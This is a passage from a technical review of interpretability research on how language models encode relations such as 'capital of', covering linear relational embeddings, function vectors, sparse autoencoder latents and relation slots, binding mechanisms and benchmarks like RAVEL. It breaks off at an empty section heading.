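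A coarse operator also need not read out an attribute that is already present. One operator for the country of a landmark, a city or a dish could select a stored country, or it could equally be a general map that computes the country from its input. Cross-evaluation can't distinguish these two possibilities.

A harder test withheld whole relations and had the network produce their operators from the relation vectors alone. The network beat guessing the most common answer on 15 of the 20 withheld relations, and beat the Jacobian method on 12. But it succeeded only where the new relation was so close to one in training that their operators were nearly interchangeable. For ordinary relations, the network had learned which known property to extract and could not construct an operator for a new one.

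### Is the answer there before the question?

A more direct test of selection is to look for the answer in an activation the relation has not influenced. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* does this with a neutral prompt, "France is known for". It averages Jacobians over several countries on this prompt, applies the average to each country's activation, and records how highly the result ranks the answer the model gives when asked for the capital. Across 28 relations in the open model OLMo-3-7B, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of LREs fitted in the usual way.

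The correlation supports the selection reading, but there are exceptions. The gender of a first name is easy for an LRE because there are only two answers, even though the neutral prompt rarely elicits it. A person's father is harder than the ranking predicts because there are hundreds of possible answers. Capitals are in between. The neutral method put the right capital among its top five tokens for 42% of countries, while an LRE fitted to capitals matched the model's answer for 87.5%. The two methods are scored differently, but the gap suggests that the capital is often already present in some form and that the relation still contributes to the answer.

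In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on whole sentences. They recorded a model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers to a question about each sentence, such as whether it is in the past, present or future tense. They then trained a linear probe to predict those probabilities from the activation for the sentence without the question, using Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) as the loss. For tense and truthfulness, the probe's top answer matched the model's with F1 scores of at least 0.90 (1 is perfect) in both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. For the language of a sentence, the score was 0.98 in Llama but 0.62 in Gemma.

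In Llama, the probe could read language and tense from early layers, but it read truthfulness and subjectivity best from the middle ones. Asking about truthfulness with "Yes/No" or "Valid/Invalid" instead of "True/False" made little difference in Llama but a substantial one in Gemma, especially in early layers. An LRE at a middle layer came close to the probe only on truthfulness, so a low LRE score does not prove that there is no linear map. However, the probe learns from thousands of sentences and could pick up information that the model never uses. The questions also have between two and twenty possible answers, so they resemble attributes more than relations such as "capital of".

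### Turning an operator into a list of directions

Selection would be convenient for dictionaries because an attribute can be a direction. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, show how to get from an operator to directions by running an LRE backwards. For the relation between a city and its country, they take the model's activation o for the answer "France" and compute

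v = average of W†(o − b)

where W† is a low-rank inverse of the LRE's matrix. Scaled to length 1, v is a direction for "located in France" in the space of city activations. To classify a city, they take the country whose direction has the largest dot product with the city's activation. To relocate Paris to Germany, they subtract the direction for France and add the one for Germany.

On Llama 2 7B, these directions classified subjects with 81% accuracy, compared with 73% for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. Edits succeeded in 78% of cases, compared with 69% for the support vector machine. The inverse worked best at a rank of about 200 out of 4,096. When Chanin and colleagues estimated the operator from a single example, accuracy across relations was 69% if the example had a different answer from the one the direction represented, and 31% if it had the same answer. For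 instance, the direction for France worked better when the example was a city in another country. They can't explain this, though they suspect that using a different answer discourages overfitting. The result suggests that the operator contains something that the relation's answers share.

For a relation such as city to country, an SAE with a latent for each country could capture most of the information that the operator reads out. Many cities are in France, so a single latent can represent that attribute for all of them, including cities absent from the dictionary's training data.

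Chanin and colleagues, however, had to leave out "capital of". Only one country has Paris as its capital, so there is no second country on which to test a direction learned from France. For the same reason, an SAE latent for "has Paris as its capital" would, among countries, fire exactly when a latent for "is France" fires, and a sparsity penalty favours merging the two. That leaves one latent per country, which is again a lookup table. A general Paris latent that also fires on text about the Louvre might stay separate if the model uses the same direction in both contexts.

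### Selecting by addition

Attribute latents don't explain how the model chooses Paris over the euro when completing a prompt about France's capital, but this choice may require something simpler than a matrix. According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of its attributes, including attributes irrelevant to the prompt. Others attend to the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers to it. The model adds the heads' outputs. Suppose that attending to "France" adds two points each to Paris, the euro and French, and attending to "capital" adds two points each to Paris, Tokyo and Rome. Paris gets four points and the others get two each. The relation's contribution in this example is the same vector for every country, so one ordinary latent could represent it.

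Xia and Kalita's result on colours fits this picture. Addition alone worked fairly well, as one would expect if the activation for a banana already contained "yellow" and the LRE's constant promoted colours in general. Other evidence suggests that the relation's signal is separable from the subject. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Wang, 2024) reports that some activations at the last position of a prompt carry only the relation and still work when transplanted into other prompts. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes to tell which of five relations a passage expressed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were right 91% of the time when they used the full outputs of the attention heads, but only 65% of the time when they used just what the heads had taken from the last token of the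 entity mentioned first.

If selection were purely additive, the matrix W could be the same for every relation and only the constant b would have to change. Swapping W between relations while keeping each relation's own b would test this. Christ and colleagues swapped W and b together, so their scores can't show whether selection is purely additive.

Selection can also work by gating, where the relation lets one part of the subject's vector through and blocks the rest. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove that a one-layer transformer can store facts this way. Each subject's vector contains its answers to all R relations, and a small MLP passes on the one for the relation in the prompt. The vectors need a dimension of only about 6R log N for N subjects. Trained models learned solutions of this kind. When the researchers froze the MLP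 and gave the subjects suitable new vectors, it answered correctly about an entirely new set of facts, which it could not have done if it had memorised the original ones. However, the task was synthetic, and the gate needs an interaction between the relation and the subject that a sum of fixed directions does not provide.

### Can SAEs separate the attributes?

Selection helps a dictionary only if its latents separate attributes. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that tests this. In one example, the model completes "Paris is in the continent of" while a researcher replaces the values of the latents believed to encode the continent with their values for Tokyo. The cause score measures whether the answer changes to "Asia", and the isolation score measures whether "People in Paris speak" still yields "French" after the same replacement. The overall score is the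 average of the two. RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least four attributes for each.

The first results, on Llama 2 7B, were poor for SAEs:

| Method | Score on new entities (%) | Score on new prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE with 16,384 latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Choose individual neurons, trained on edits | 52.2 | 49.8 |
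| Find a subspace, trained on edits and isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The best method had a large advantage because it learned from examples of what each edit should and should not change. The SAE was trained without such examples, and a classifier then picked its latents. Even the best method could not separate a city's country from its language, so some of the entanglement may be in the model itself. Huang and colleagues also found that attributes became easier to separate in later layers, with the best score for "country" at layer 16 of 32.

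Newer RAVEL scores are higher. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reports 0.706 for an SAE with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, and the score barely changed across random seeds. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.717, with the intended attribute changing in about 70% of cases and the others staying the same in about 74%. Not all of the rise since 2024 is due to better dictionaries, because the model and the test have also changed. The version of RAVEL in *SAEBench* (2025), a standard collection of SAE evaluations, trains a mask to decide which latents to replace, so the selection of latents is now supervised too. Chanin also notes that nobody can check RAVEL against known true features, because it requires a real language model.

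Results were less encouraging on a second benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), which compared methods for locating the variables a model uses in a task. SAE latents did no better than raw neurons. Current SAEs thus separate attributes well enough for some edits, but a claim that a latent encodes only a city's country needs its own test. RAVEL also provides little evidence about capitals, because its cities share their countries and languages with many other cities.

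### Where selection is not enough

Arithmetic is the clearest problem for the selection reading. Christ and colleagues built a set of 50 relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 13", withheld a quarter of them, and used the tensor network to produce the missing operators, which gave the right answer 96% of the time on average. If operators only selected attributes already present, the activation for 13 would have to store 19, 20, 21 and dozens of other answers, each under its own label. A simpler explanation is that numbers are arranged so that adding 7 is the same movement from any number, as on Paccanaro and Hinton's circle. The network could then derive the operator for "+7" from those for "+6" and "+8".

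When the relations' vectors were replaced with random ones, the network could still memorise its training examples, but its accuracy on unseen number pairs collapsed, confirming that it had relied on the order among the relations. However, the network learned from correct answers rather than GPT-J's own, so the result shows that GPT-J's vectors for numbers permit such a family of maps, but not whether GPT-J uses one when it adds.

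Word forms are harder to classify. Xia and Kalita found that the matrix accounts for nearly all of the LRE's performance on them, which rules out selection by addition. They also tested plurals in Llama-7b in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, where the matrix alone scored 56% and the full LRE 68%. But a matrix can pick out a stored plural by reading one part of the vector and ignoring the rest, so these scores don't show that the model computes the plural from the singular.

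Relations without a good LRE are hard to capture for a different reason. The LRE for a person's father scores only 7.5%, which suggests that the person's activation doesn't contain the father's name in a form that a matrix could read. The model may store the link between the two in an attention head, as Geva and colleagues observed for some facts. An SAE trained on the residual stream would then show the head's output but not the link.

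To answer questions like "the mother of the wife of x" by selecting a stored answer, a model needs an entry in x's vector for every two-step path, or 2,500 entries for 50 relations. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that as chains get longer, a model answering in one pass needs either vectors that grow exponentially with the number of steps or much larger weights. Writing out the intermediate steps removes this requirement. A model that answers such questions without writing out the steps probably computes some of the mapping instead of only selecting stored answers.

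Even if the later layers only select an attribute that is already present, earlier layers must have added Paris to the activation for France. Geva and colleagues attribute most of this step to the early MLPs, and an LRE usually starts after it has happened. A dictionary with a Paris latent and a latent for "capital" could therefore explain how the model chooses its answer without explaining how it got from France to Paris, which may well be through a lookup table.

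## When a latent fires for a relation, what does it do?

At best, an ordinary dictionary has a latent that fires whenever the model is prompted for a capital, and that makes the model name a capital when a researcher forces it on. Researchers have found latents much like this for several relations. But such a latent has only one decoder direction, which is the same for every country, so something else must determine whether the model names Paris or Tokyo.

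### One vector that triggers a task

Researchers found vectors with this effect before anyone looked for them in dictionaries. A language model that reads "hot → cold, up → down, big →" will usually continue with "small", although the prompt never mentions antonyms. This ability to pick up a task from examples is called in-context learning. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for where the model represents the task. They averaged each attention head's output at the last position over many prompts for one task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They inserted one head's average at a time into the model's run on these shuffled prompts and measured how much it raised the probability of the right answer. A few heads in the early-middle layers had most of the effect. The function vector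 for a task is the sum of these heads' averages (ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J).

Adding the vector at layer 9 to prompts with no examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and its accuracy on capitals reached 83.2%. These scores cover only questions that GPT-J answers correctly when given ten examples. The vector also works in ordinary prose. GPT-J normally continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the capital vector added it continues with Amsterdam.

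Todd and colleagues argue that a function vector triggers a task without performing it. No fixed offset can turn every word into its antonym. If adding v to the vector for "big" gave "small", adding v to "small" would have to give "big", so 2v would be zero and the two words would have the same vector. Yet the antonym function vector produces antonyms 48.2% of the time. They also found that function vectors have almost no effect near the end of the network. An offset that performed the mapping should still work there, as the vector that Merullo and colleagues found does, so later layers evidently have to process function vectors first.

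Capitals are a less clear case than antonyms. The capital vector decodes to "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid" when passed through the model's output stage, so it may partly work by promoting capitals in general, as in the additive selection described earlier. To test this, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that decode to the same top 100 words as the originals. The new capital vector scored 58.1% on its task, but the new antonym vector scored only 4.8%. A capital vector that matched the original across the whole vocabulary did unexpectedly worse, at 29.0%, though both capital scores varied a lot between runs.

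Function vectors can also be combined to some extent. Adding the vector for "copy the last item" to the one for "capital of the first country in a list", then subtracting the one for "copy the first item", should give a vector for the capital of the last country. With this vector, GPT-J answered correctly 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt gave ten examples. The same method scored 7% for antonyms. Even the successful case combines choosing a word with transforming it, which is easier than chaining two relations to get from Mount Fuji to Japan to Tokyo.

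### What a single vector leaves out

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that an injected task vector (a close relative of the function vector) recovers only part of the behaviour that examples produce. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) mixed a task with its inverse, so that a prompt might contain both "a → A" and "B → b". On these mixed tasks, Llama-7B was much less accurate with a task vector than with ten examples in the prompt.

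| Task, in both directions at once | Ten examples | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present tense and gerund | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular and plural | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English and French | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Adjective and antonym | 0.83 | 0.73 |

On the first four pairs, task vectors for a single direction scored between 0.70 and 0.99, so the difficulty comes from the mixing.

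Dong and colleagues explain this by proposing that a task vector acts like a single example. In the simplified transformer they analyse, one example (x, y) lets the model estimate only the rank-one map yxᵀ. If such a map takes x to y and y back to x, both vectors lie on one line, and y must equal x or −x. Copying fits y = x, and antonyms fit y = −x if words with opposite meanings have roughly opposite vectors.

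A simpler possible explanation is that the vector only specifies what kind of answer to give, such as an upper-case letter. A fixed specification would not work for every input in the mixed task, because the right kind of answer depends on the input. Antonyms don't have this problem because the opposite of an adjective is another adjective. Dong and colleagues report that the vectors often led to the right letter in the wrong case, which fits both explanations.

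One remedy is to let the vector depend on the query. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) computes it as v = f(x, Z), where x is the query and Z is the set of examples. Replacing a linear f with a small two-layer network raised accuracy further, to 77.74%. But f is a map, so a dictionary would have to represent f instead of a vector.

### Latents that detect a task and latents that execute it

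A function vector is extracted from attention heads, so it need not correspond to any latent in a dictionary. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) looked for the latents behind such vectors in Gemma-1 2B, an 18-layer model. They averaged the activations at the arrow tokens in layer 12 to get a task vector and passed it through an SAE. The SAE used more than ten latents, most of them irrelevant to the task, and its reconstruction had a weaker effect than the original vector. An average over many prompts is unlike the single activations the SAE was trained on.

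They therefore adjusted the sparse code θ directly, by minimising

L(θ) = −log p(correct answers | model steered with θ) + λ‖θ‖₁

The first term keeps latents that help the model do the task, and the second drops the rest. This "cleaning" removed about 70% of the active latents while preserving or improving the vector's effect.

Many of the remaining latents were what Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution latents, which fire just before the answer. For example, an antonym latent fires on "and" in ordinary text containing "hot and cold". On prompts made of examples, 89.8% of these latents' total activation fell on the arrows between inputs and answers. When forced on, most of them improved performance on only one task, although related translation tasks shared a latent and needed another to specify the language.

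Task-detection latents fire on answers already in the prompt, such as "cold" after "hot →", and 96.8% of their activation fell on the answers in the examples. Steering with them worked best at layer 11, just before the execution latents. When the researchers removed the detection latents' directions and held the attention patterns fixed, the matching execution latents fired less, though the link was weak for two tasks, a person's profession and the gerund of a verb. For a prompt such as "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Italy →", these results suggest that detection latents would fire on "Paris" and "Tokyo", attention would carry their signal to the last arrow, and an execution latent would fire there.

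The name "execution" overstates what these latents do, though. The antonym latent needs later layers to help produce "cold" for one input and "small" for another. Task vectors also lost much of their effect in the last layers of Gemma, as function vectors did in GPT-J. The experiments show that these latents help start the task, but not how the model carries it out. A few latents don't account for the whole process, either. Recovering 60% of the model's performance took about 500 nodes, each a latent paired with a type of token, and that count excludes the first ten layers.

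*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to ten countries and their capitals, currencies and languages. It identifies one group of SAE latents for each country and another for each relation, then suppresses and amplifies these groups to elicit counterfactual answers. Replacing the "China" group should change which country's capital the model names, and replacing the "capital city" group should change which fact it gives about China. To the extent that this works, the relation group signals which relation to apply but does not itself map the country to the answer.

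### A slot for every relation

Kharlapenko and colleagues had to search for their latents. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead trains an SAE with a latent, called a slot, reserved in advance for each relation. This is the most favorable setup for getting a latent to act as a selector.

They invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city, and trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters, 12 layers) to memorise their biographies and answer questions about them. Then they froze the model and trained an SAE on its activations at the last token of each question. The SAE has 100,000 ordinary latents and six slots. Its loss has four parts:

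L = L_SAE + λ_bind L_bind + λ_⊥ L_⊥ + λ_val L_val

L_SAE is the usual combination of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. L_bind treats the six slot activations as scores for the six relations and penalises the SAE when the correct relation doesn't get a high probability. L_⊥ penalises correlation between the slots and the ordinary latents, to keep information about the relation in the slots. L_val trains a small network to predict the first token of the answer from the slot's activation, which encourages the slot to carry information useful for answering. The later interventions don't use this network. Training begins with reconstruction alone and adds the other terms afterwards.

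Only the reconstruction error in L_SAE involves the decoder. The other terms affect when a slot fires, and training does not optimize slots to change the model's answers. A slot that fires on questions about universities, for example, should therefore have a decoder direction that resembles the average change those questions make to the activation. Researchers obtain task vectors in a similar way.

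The slots work best in the middle of the network. At layer 6, diagonal accuracy was 1.00, meaning the right slot had the highest activation for every relation. On question wordings that were not in its training data, the SAE selected the right slot 91.2% of the time. At layer 0, diagonal accuracy was 0.238, not much better than the 0.167 expected by chance. The drawback was a reconstruction error about 1,100 times larger at layer 6 than at layer 0, although later layers may be harder to reconstruct in any case.

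An SAE of the same kind trained without labels spread each relation over hundreds or thousands of latents. Yang and colleagues measured this by computing each latent's share p_k of the average activation on questions about a relation, then taking exp(−Σ p_k log p_k). The result is 1 if a single latent has all the activation and n if n latents share it equally. For the SAE trained with labels, it was usually about 1. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary SAE, because latents for a person's name or the end of a question also count, so the result could be high even if one latent cleanly represented "university". Still, no single latent had more than a tiny share of the activation.

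### The swap test

To find out whether the slots affect answers, Yang and colleagues asked about one relation and turned on the slot for another. In the simplest description of the edit, they add a multiple of the slot's decoder direction to the activation h:

h′ = h + αd_j

where d_j is the decoder direction of the target slot and α is the strength. For example, they asked where Thomas Heath Stafford went to college and turned on the slot for birth dates. The model answered "2, March, 1981", which is his birth date. A swap succeeds only if the model gives the correct value for that person.

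At layer 6, the success rate was 54% at strength 1, about 85% at strength 2, and 23% at strength 10. The paper also reports a success rate of 94.8%. Like the 85%, it is for one-hop questions (those with a single relation), but the paper gives no layer or strength for it, and it doesn't appear in the detailed results for layer 6. The 85% figure is therefore the better one to use.

The edit for "university" adds the same vector for every person. Yet with that slot on, the model answers "Florida International University" for Grace Wendy Rivera and "University of Wisconsin–Madison" for Jennifer Donovan Pruitt. Since the slot can't contain everyone's answer, the information about the person must come from the rest of the activation or from earlier positions in the prompt, and the frozen layers after layer 6 must combine it with the slot's signal. These layers may compute the university from the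 name, or they may only extract an attribute that the activations already encode. In both cases, the slot selects the relation and the model's own weights produce the answer.

Failed swaps support the same conclusion. At strength 2, 115 of the 154 failures (75%) still gave an answer of the right type, such as the wrong university when the target was a university. In some of these, the swap may have changed nothing, because a birth city and a work city are both cities. But the share is higher without the swaps towards either kind of city, at 71 of 82 (87%). At strength 10, most swaps failed, and 83% of the failures had the right type. A stronger push thus made the model worse at finding the person's own value but usually left the type correct.

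The separation is even clearer when the prompt mentions nobody. Yang and colleagues also steered the model on openings such as "Once upon a time,". With the birth-date slot on, one continuation began with "27, July, 1991" and then gave a name, Bryan Caleb Atkins. The slot had determined that a date should come next, and the model supplied the particular date and name.

### Is a reliable selector enough?

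For many purposes it may not matter that a slot isn't an operator. Someone who wants to detect when a model is retrieving a person's birth date needs a reliable signal, and can block the answer without understanding how the model finds the date. Yang and colleagues list monitoring and model editing among the uses of their method. Steering also seems to do little damage to the text. A language model judge rated fluency at 2.1 out of 5 with steering and 2.0 without, though the low baseline leaves little room to fall.

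This defence of selectors is fair, and some of these uses would gain nothing from an operator, but selectors have so far been reliable only with a short list of relations and familiar wording. In a larger test with 91 relations, such as a country's capital, the right slot had the highest activation on 98.7% of training questions but on only 75.7% of questions outside the training distribution. That is far above chance (about 1%), but a monitor that misses a quarter of unfamiliar questions would be hard to rely on. The test's scores cover detection but not swaps. Because researchers assign the slots in advance, a relation missing from the list has no slot.

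Editing individual facts is harder for a selector. Yang and colleagues present their swaps as a demonstration of such editing, but a swap changes which question the model answers, not the stored facts. Turning on a slot for "capital of" could make a model answer "Paris" when asked about France's currency, but it could not make the model output "Lyon" for France's capital while leaving Japan's capital as it was. The slot also would not reveal an error, because it would fire for Australia just as it does for France even if the model had stored Sydney as Australia's capital.

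Control breaks down most clearly on questions with two relations. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 20 relations between people and asked questions such as "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?" The model has to name the intermediate person, Dominic, and then the final one, Gerald. The slot for "reports to" should fire at the first name and the slot for "friend of" at the second. Diagonal accuracy was again 100%, but swaps succeeded only 7.86% of the time at the best strength tested. With an SAE trained without labels, they succeeded between about 1.5% and 2.7% of the time.

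Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's reliance on attention to many earlier positions when it computes the final name. An edit at one position in one layer can't redirect the whole computation. If they are right, controlling a chain of relations would take edits in several places. A researcher would first have to know where the model applies each relation, and a slot that only indicates which relation is involved doesn't provide that information.

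## Do sparse autoencoders recover relational structure that a model is known to use?

Yang and colleagues chose their relations in advance and trained a slot for each one. An ordinary SAE is trained without preassigned slots, so if it has no latent for a relation, researchers can't easily tell whether training failed or the model represents the relation in some other way. They can avoid this problem by studying small models, because they can trace how these models work and so know what a dictionary should contain.

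Most of these tests concern binding in context, where the text itself links the entities and another text may link them differently. After reading "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London.", for example, a model has to keep track of who lives in which city. "Capital of" is a stored relation, so when a prompt mentions France but not Paris, the model has to get Paris from its weights. Tests of binding can show whether latents match the parts of a relational statement, but they never require the model to work out one entity from another.

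### A small model that looks up facts

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) examines a two-layer transformer with attention but no MLPs, trained on made-up facts. A co-author's write-up of the project, *Investigating Relational Composition*, gives the details. Each prompt lists five to eight facts, each written as an entity, a relation, a value and a comma. It ends with a question that names a relation and an entity, and the model has to return the matching value. The question puts the relation first so that the model can't succeed just by spotting a repeated sequence and copying what came next. After training on 16 million examples, the model answered every test question correctly.

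In the first layer, one attention head writes an address at each comma that identifies the fact's entity and relation, and another head writes the fact's value, called the payload. The second layer's attention compares the question with every address by dot product and copies the payload from the best match.

The model could have used an arbitrary address vector for each of the 1,000 pairs of entity and relation. Instead the address is very nearly a sum:

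address(e, r) ≈ μ + u_e + v_r

Here μ is the same for every fact, u_e depends only on the entity, and v_r depends only on the relation. Their sum accounts for 99.8% of the variance among the 1,000 average addresses, and a linear probe can identify the entity and relation from the address with 100% accuracy.

The model also uses these addresses. When the team copied the address of the requested fact onto another fact's comma, the model no longer clearly favoured either value. When they also corrupted the original address, it switched to the other fact's value. The gap between the two answers' scores went from about 24.5 in favour of the right answer to about 24.5 against it.

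They then trained SAEs on the output of the head that writes addresses and on the residual stream after the first layer. Each SAE had 1,024 latents, with about eight active at a time. The SAEs were excellent by the usual standards, since they explained at least 99.7% of the variance and their reconstructions preserved the model's full accuracy on the task.

The team scored the latents by F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of the target's occurrences it fires on). They took the highest F1 for each target and averaged these scores over targets.

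| Target | Where the SAE was trained | Average best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Output of the address head | 0.585 |
| Relation | Output of the address head | 0.778 |
| Entity and relation together | Residual stream | 0.195 |
| Payload | Residual stream | 0.958 |

### Should an address have one latent or two?

The score of 0.195 does not necessarily mean that the dictionary failed. If the address is a sum of two parts, an accurate dictionary should have one latent for Alice and another for "lives in", which together make up the address. A single latent for the combination would hide the structure that the model uses. The probe's perfect score is not evidence of a joint direction, because a linear probe can rate each pair by adding a score for the entity to a score for the relation.

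This reply accounts for the joint score almost exactly. Suppose that the 1,000 pairs come from 100 entities and 10 relations, which would fit the 100 possible payloads. A perfect latent for Alice fires on every fact that says where Alice lives, so its recall is 1. But only a tenth of its firings are on "lives in", so its precision is 0.1:

F1 = 2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.18

An SAE that split every address perfectly into its two parts would score about 0.18 on the joint target, and the actual SAE scored 0.195. The joint score alone is therefore not evidence against the SAE.

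The low scores for entities and relations are harder to explain away, because clean latents for them should score close to 1, as the payload latents do. Even with no false positives, a latent would have to miss almost three-fifths of an entity's occurrences to score as low as 0.585. The SAE thus seems to have learned neither latents for whole addresses nor clean latents for their parts. The reconstructions still work, so the code must contain the information, presumably spread across several latents.

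Some of this may come from the settings. An additive address needs two active latents, and an SAE with a budget of eight will tend to use the others too. The dictionary is also about nine times larger than a list of 110 parts, which leaves room for latents that stand for Alice with some relations but not others. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a forum post, examines a related worry, that a penalty on latent activations leads SAEs to learn common combinations in place of their components. A budget of eight should create little pressure to combine the two parts of an address, though. Training smaller dictionaries with fewer active latents would be an easy way to test how much the settings matter.

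Another way to tell parts from combinations is to leave some combinations out of the fitting data. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) does this with DISCOVER, a method that approximates a network's activations using pairs of roles and fillers, such as a position in a sequence and the letter that occupies it. The approximation still works for the omitted pairs on networks known to bind roles and fillers systematically, but it fails on networks known to lack such binding. For the address SAE, the equivalent test would withhold facts about where Alice lives while keeping other facts about Alice and other people's homes. Latents for the parts should still work for the missing pair.

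In *Investigating Relational Composition*, the latents reconstruct activations almost perfectly but don't correspond to the variables the model uses. The paper does not go as far as calling the address "dark matter" in Wattenberg and Viégas's sense, and that caution seems right for a single toy model.

### Order carried by amounts

In the lookup model each fact has its own comma, so no vector has to hold two addresses. The two-latent reply is harder to defend when one vector must hold two entities and keep their roles apart. *Order by Scale* (2025) examines a small attention-only transformer that does this. The model marks which item came first by the relative size of the two contributions, rather than by putting the items through different matrices as in the binding scheme described earlier. For example, 0.7x + 0.3y could mean that x came first, and 0.3x + 0.7y the reverse.

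An SAE with one latent for x and one for y would activate the same two latents for either order of x and y. The ratio of their activation values would still encode the order, but someone who read only the names of the active latents could not tell which order it was.

A follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026), trained SAEs on this model, whose task is to copy two items in the right order. In one SAE, a single latent had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second. For 98% of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. Scaling this one latent made the model swap the two items in 49.8% of all outputs, and in 77.8% of the outputs where the latent was active. The latent was therefore active for about 64% of outputs, which is hardly sparse.

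This is a success for an SAE, because training without labels produced a latent that encodes a relation and controls the model's behaviour. However, the relation has only two values, which a single direction can separate by its strength. The same method would not map France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo.

The result is also a reason to re-examine the latents that fire on a large share of tokens in real language models. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes some that seem to represent whatever the current text is about. They come in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the active member often switches when the main topic or entity changes. A judge could often say what such a latent meant when the examples came from one text, but found it unclear much more often when they came from different texts. The paper can't rule out that these directions are just hard to interpret.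 But if they do bind to the topic of each text, no fixed label would fit them, and they would look meaningless when labelled in the usual way, from examples across many documents.

### Do the parts stay the same in larger models?

There is some evidence that real language models also bind by addition. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposes that a model links an entity to its attribute by adding matching vectors, called binding IDs, to their activations. The experiment shifted the activations of two attributes by the estimated difference between their IDs, so that each carried the other's ID. The model's accuracy, scored against the original text, fell from above 99% to below 3%. Shifting the entities had the same effect, while random vectors had none. Binding IDs are only part of the mechanism. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), models retrieve a bound entity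 partly by its position in the list, partly by the word it goes with, and partly through a pointer to the entity itself. A latent for any one of these would explain only some of the answers.

The two-latent reply also depends on the latent for a part staying active when the part appears in a combination. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this with simple descriptions in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. If latents stood for independent properties, the latents active on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" should stay active in "This is a yellow shovel", with some added for yellow. They built 200 such sequences, with up to five adjectives before each noun, and counted how many of the noun's original latents were still active on the noun.

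Typically 20% to 60% of them had gone, and the losses grew as adjectives accumulated. The pattern was broadly the same in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. SAEs are capable of doing better, because wide ones trained on synthetic sums of known features did keep the latents of both parts. (SAEs that always keep a fixed number of latents active can't pass the test at all, since every new latent has to push out an old one.)

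Bolik and colleagues looked for the missing latents in earlier layers. About 60% of those missing in the middle of the network had been active in earlier layers, usually on the noun itself. Of these, about 80% had dropped to near zero at the noun and few had become strongly negative, so the adjective seldom suppressed them. Overlap between directions could explain some of the losses. Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one, is another possible explanation, but Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed similar losses.

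Three caveats make this result less damaging. The count treats all nonzero values alike, so losing a weakly active latent that falls below its threshold counts as much as losing a strongly active one. The lost latents also scored slightly lower on automatic tests of interpretability, so the latents that best express "shovel" may be among those that remain. And nobody knows which features the model uses to represent a yellow shovel. Still, the latents a researcher finds for "France" alone may be a poor guide to those active when "France" follows "The capital of".

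*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) compares latents for objects with latents for a relation between them. For a construction safety task, Zhou edited photographs to make 355 pairs of images, with the same worker close to an excavator in one image and well clear of it in the other. Zhou then asked vision-language models whether the worker was in danger. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Zhou compared linear probes with the best single SAE latent for each property. The scores below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

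| Property | Linear probe | Best single latent |
|---|---|---|
| A worker is present | 1.000 | 0.857 |
| An excavator is present | 0.999 | 0.826 |
| The worker is near the excavator | 0.823 | 0.548 |

The model makes some use of the relation, since it gave the near image the higher probability of danger in 79% of pairs. But the best single latent for the relation is barely better than guessing. Zhou concludes that many latents together represent the relation.

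Other explanations are possible. The SAEs had four times as many latents as the activations have dimensions, but they were trained on only 44,907 images, which is very few for a dictionary of that size, and they left 16% to 20% of the variance unexplained. A small group of latents might do much better than the best single one, especially if distance is a matter of degree. The probe also failed on unedited photographs, where its AUROC fell to 0.521. It may have learned something specific to the edited images, in which case there was no general "near" feature for an SAE to find. The object probes, by contrast, worked on the unedited photographs too.

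### Who did what to whom

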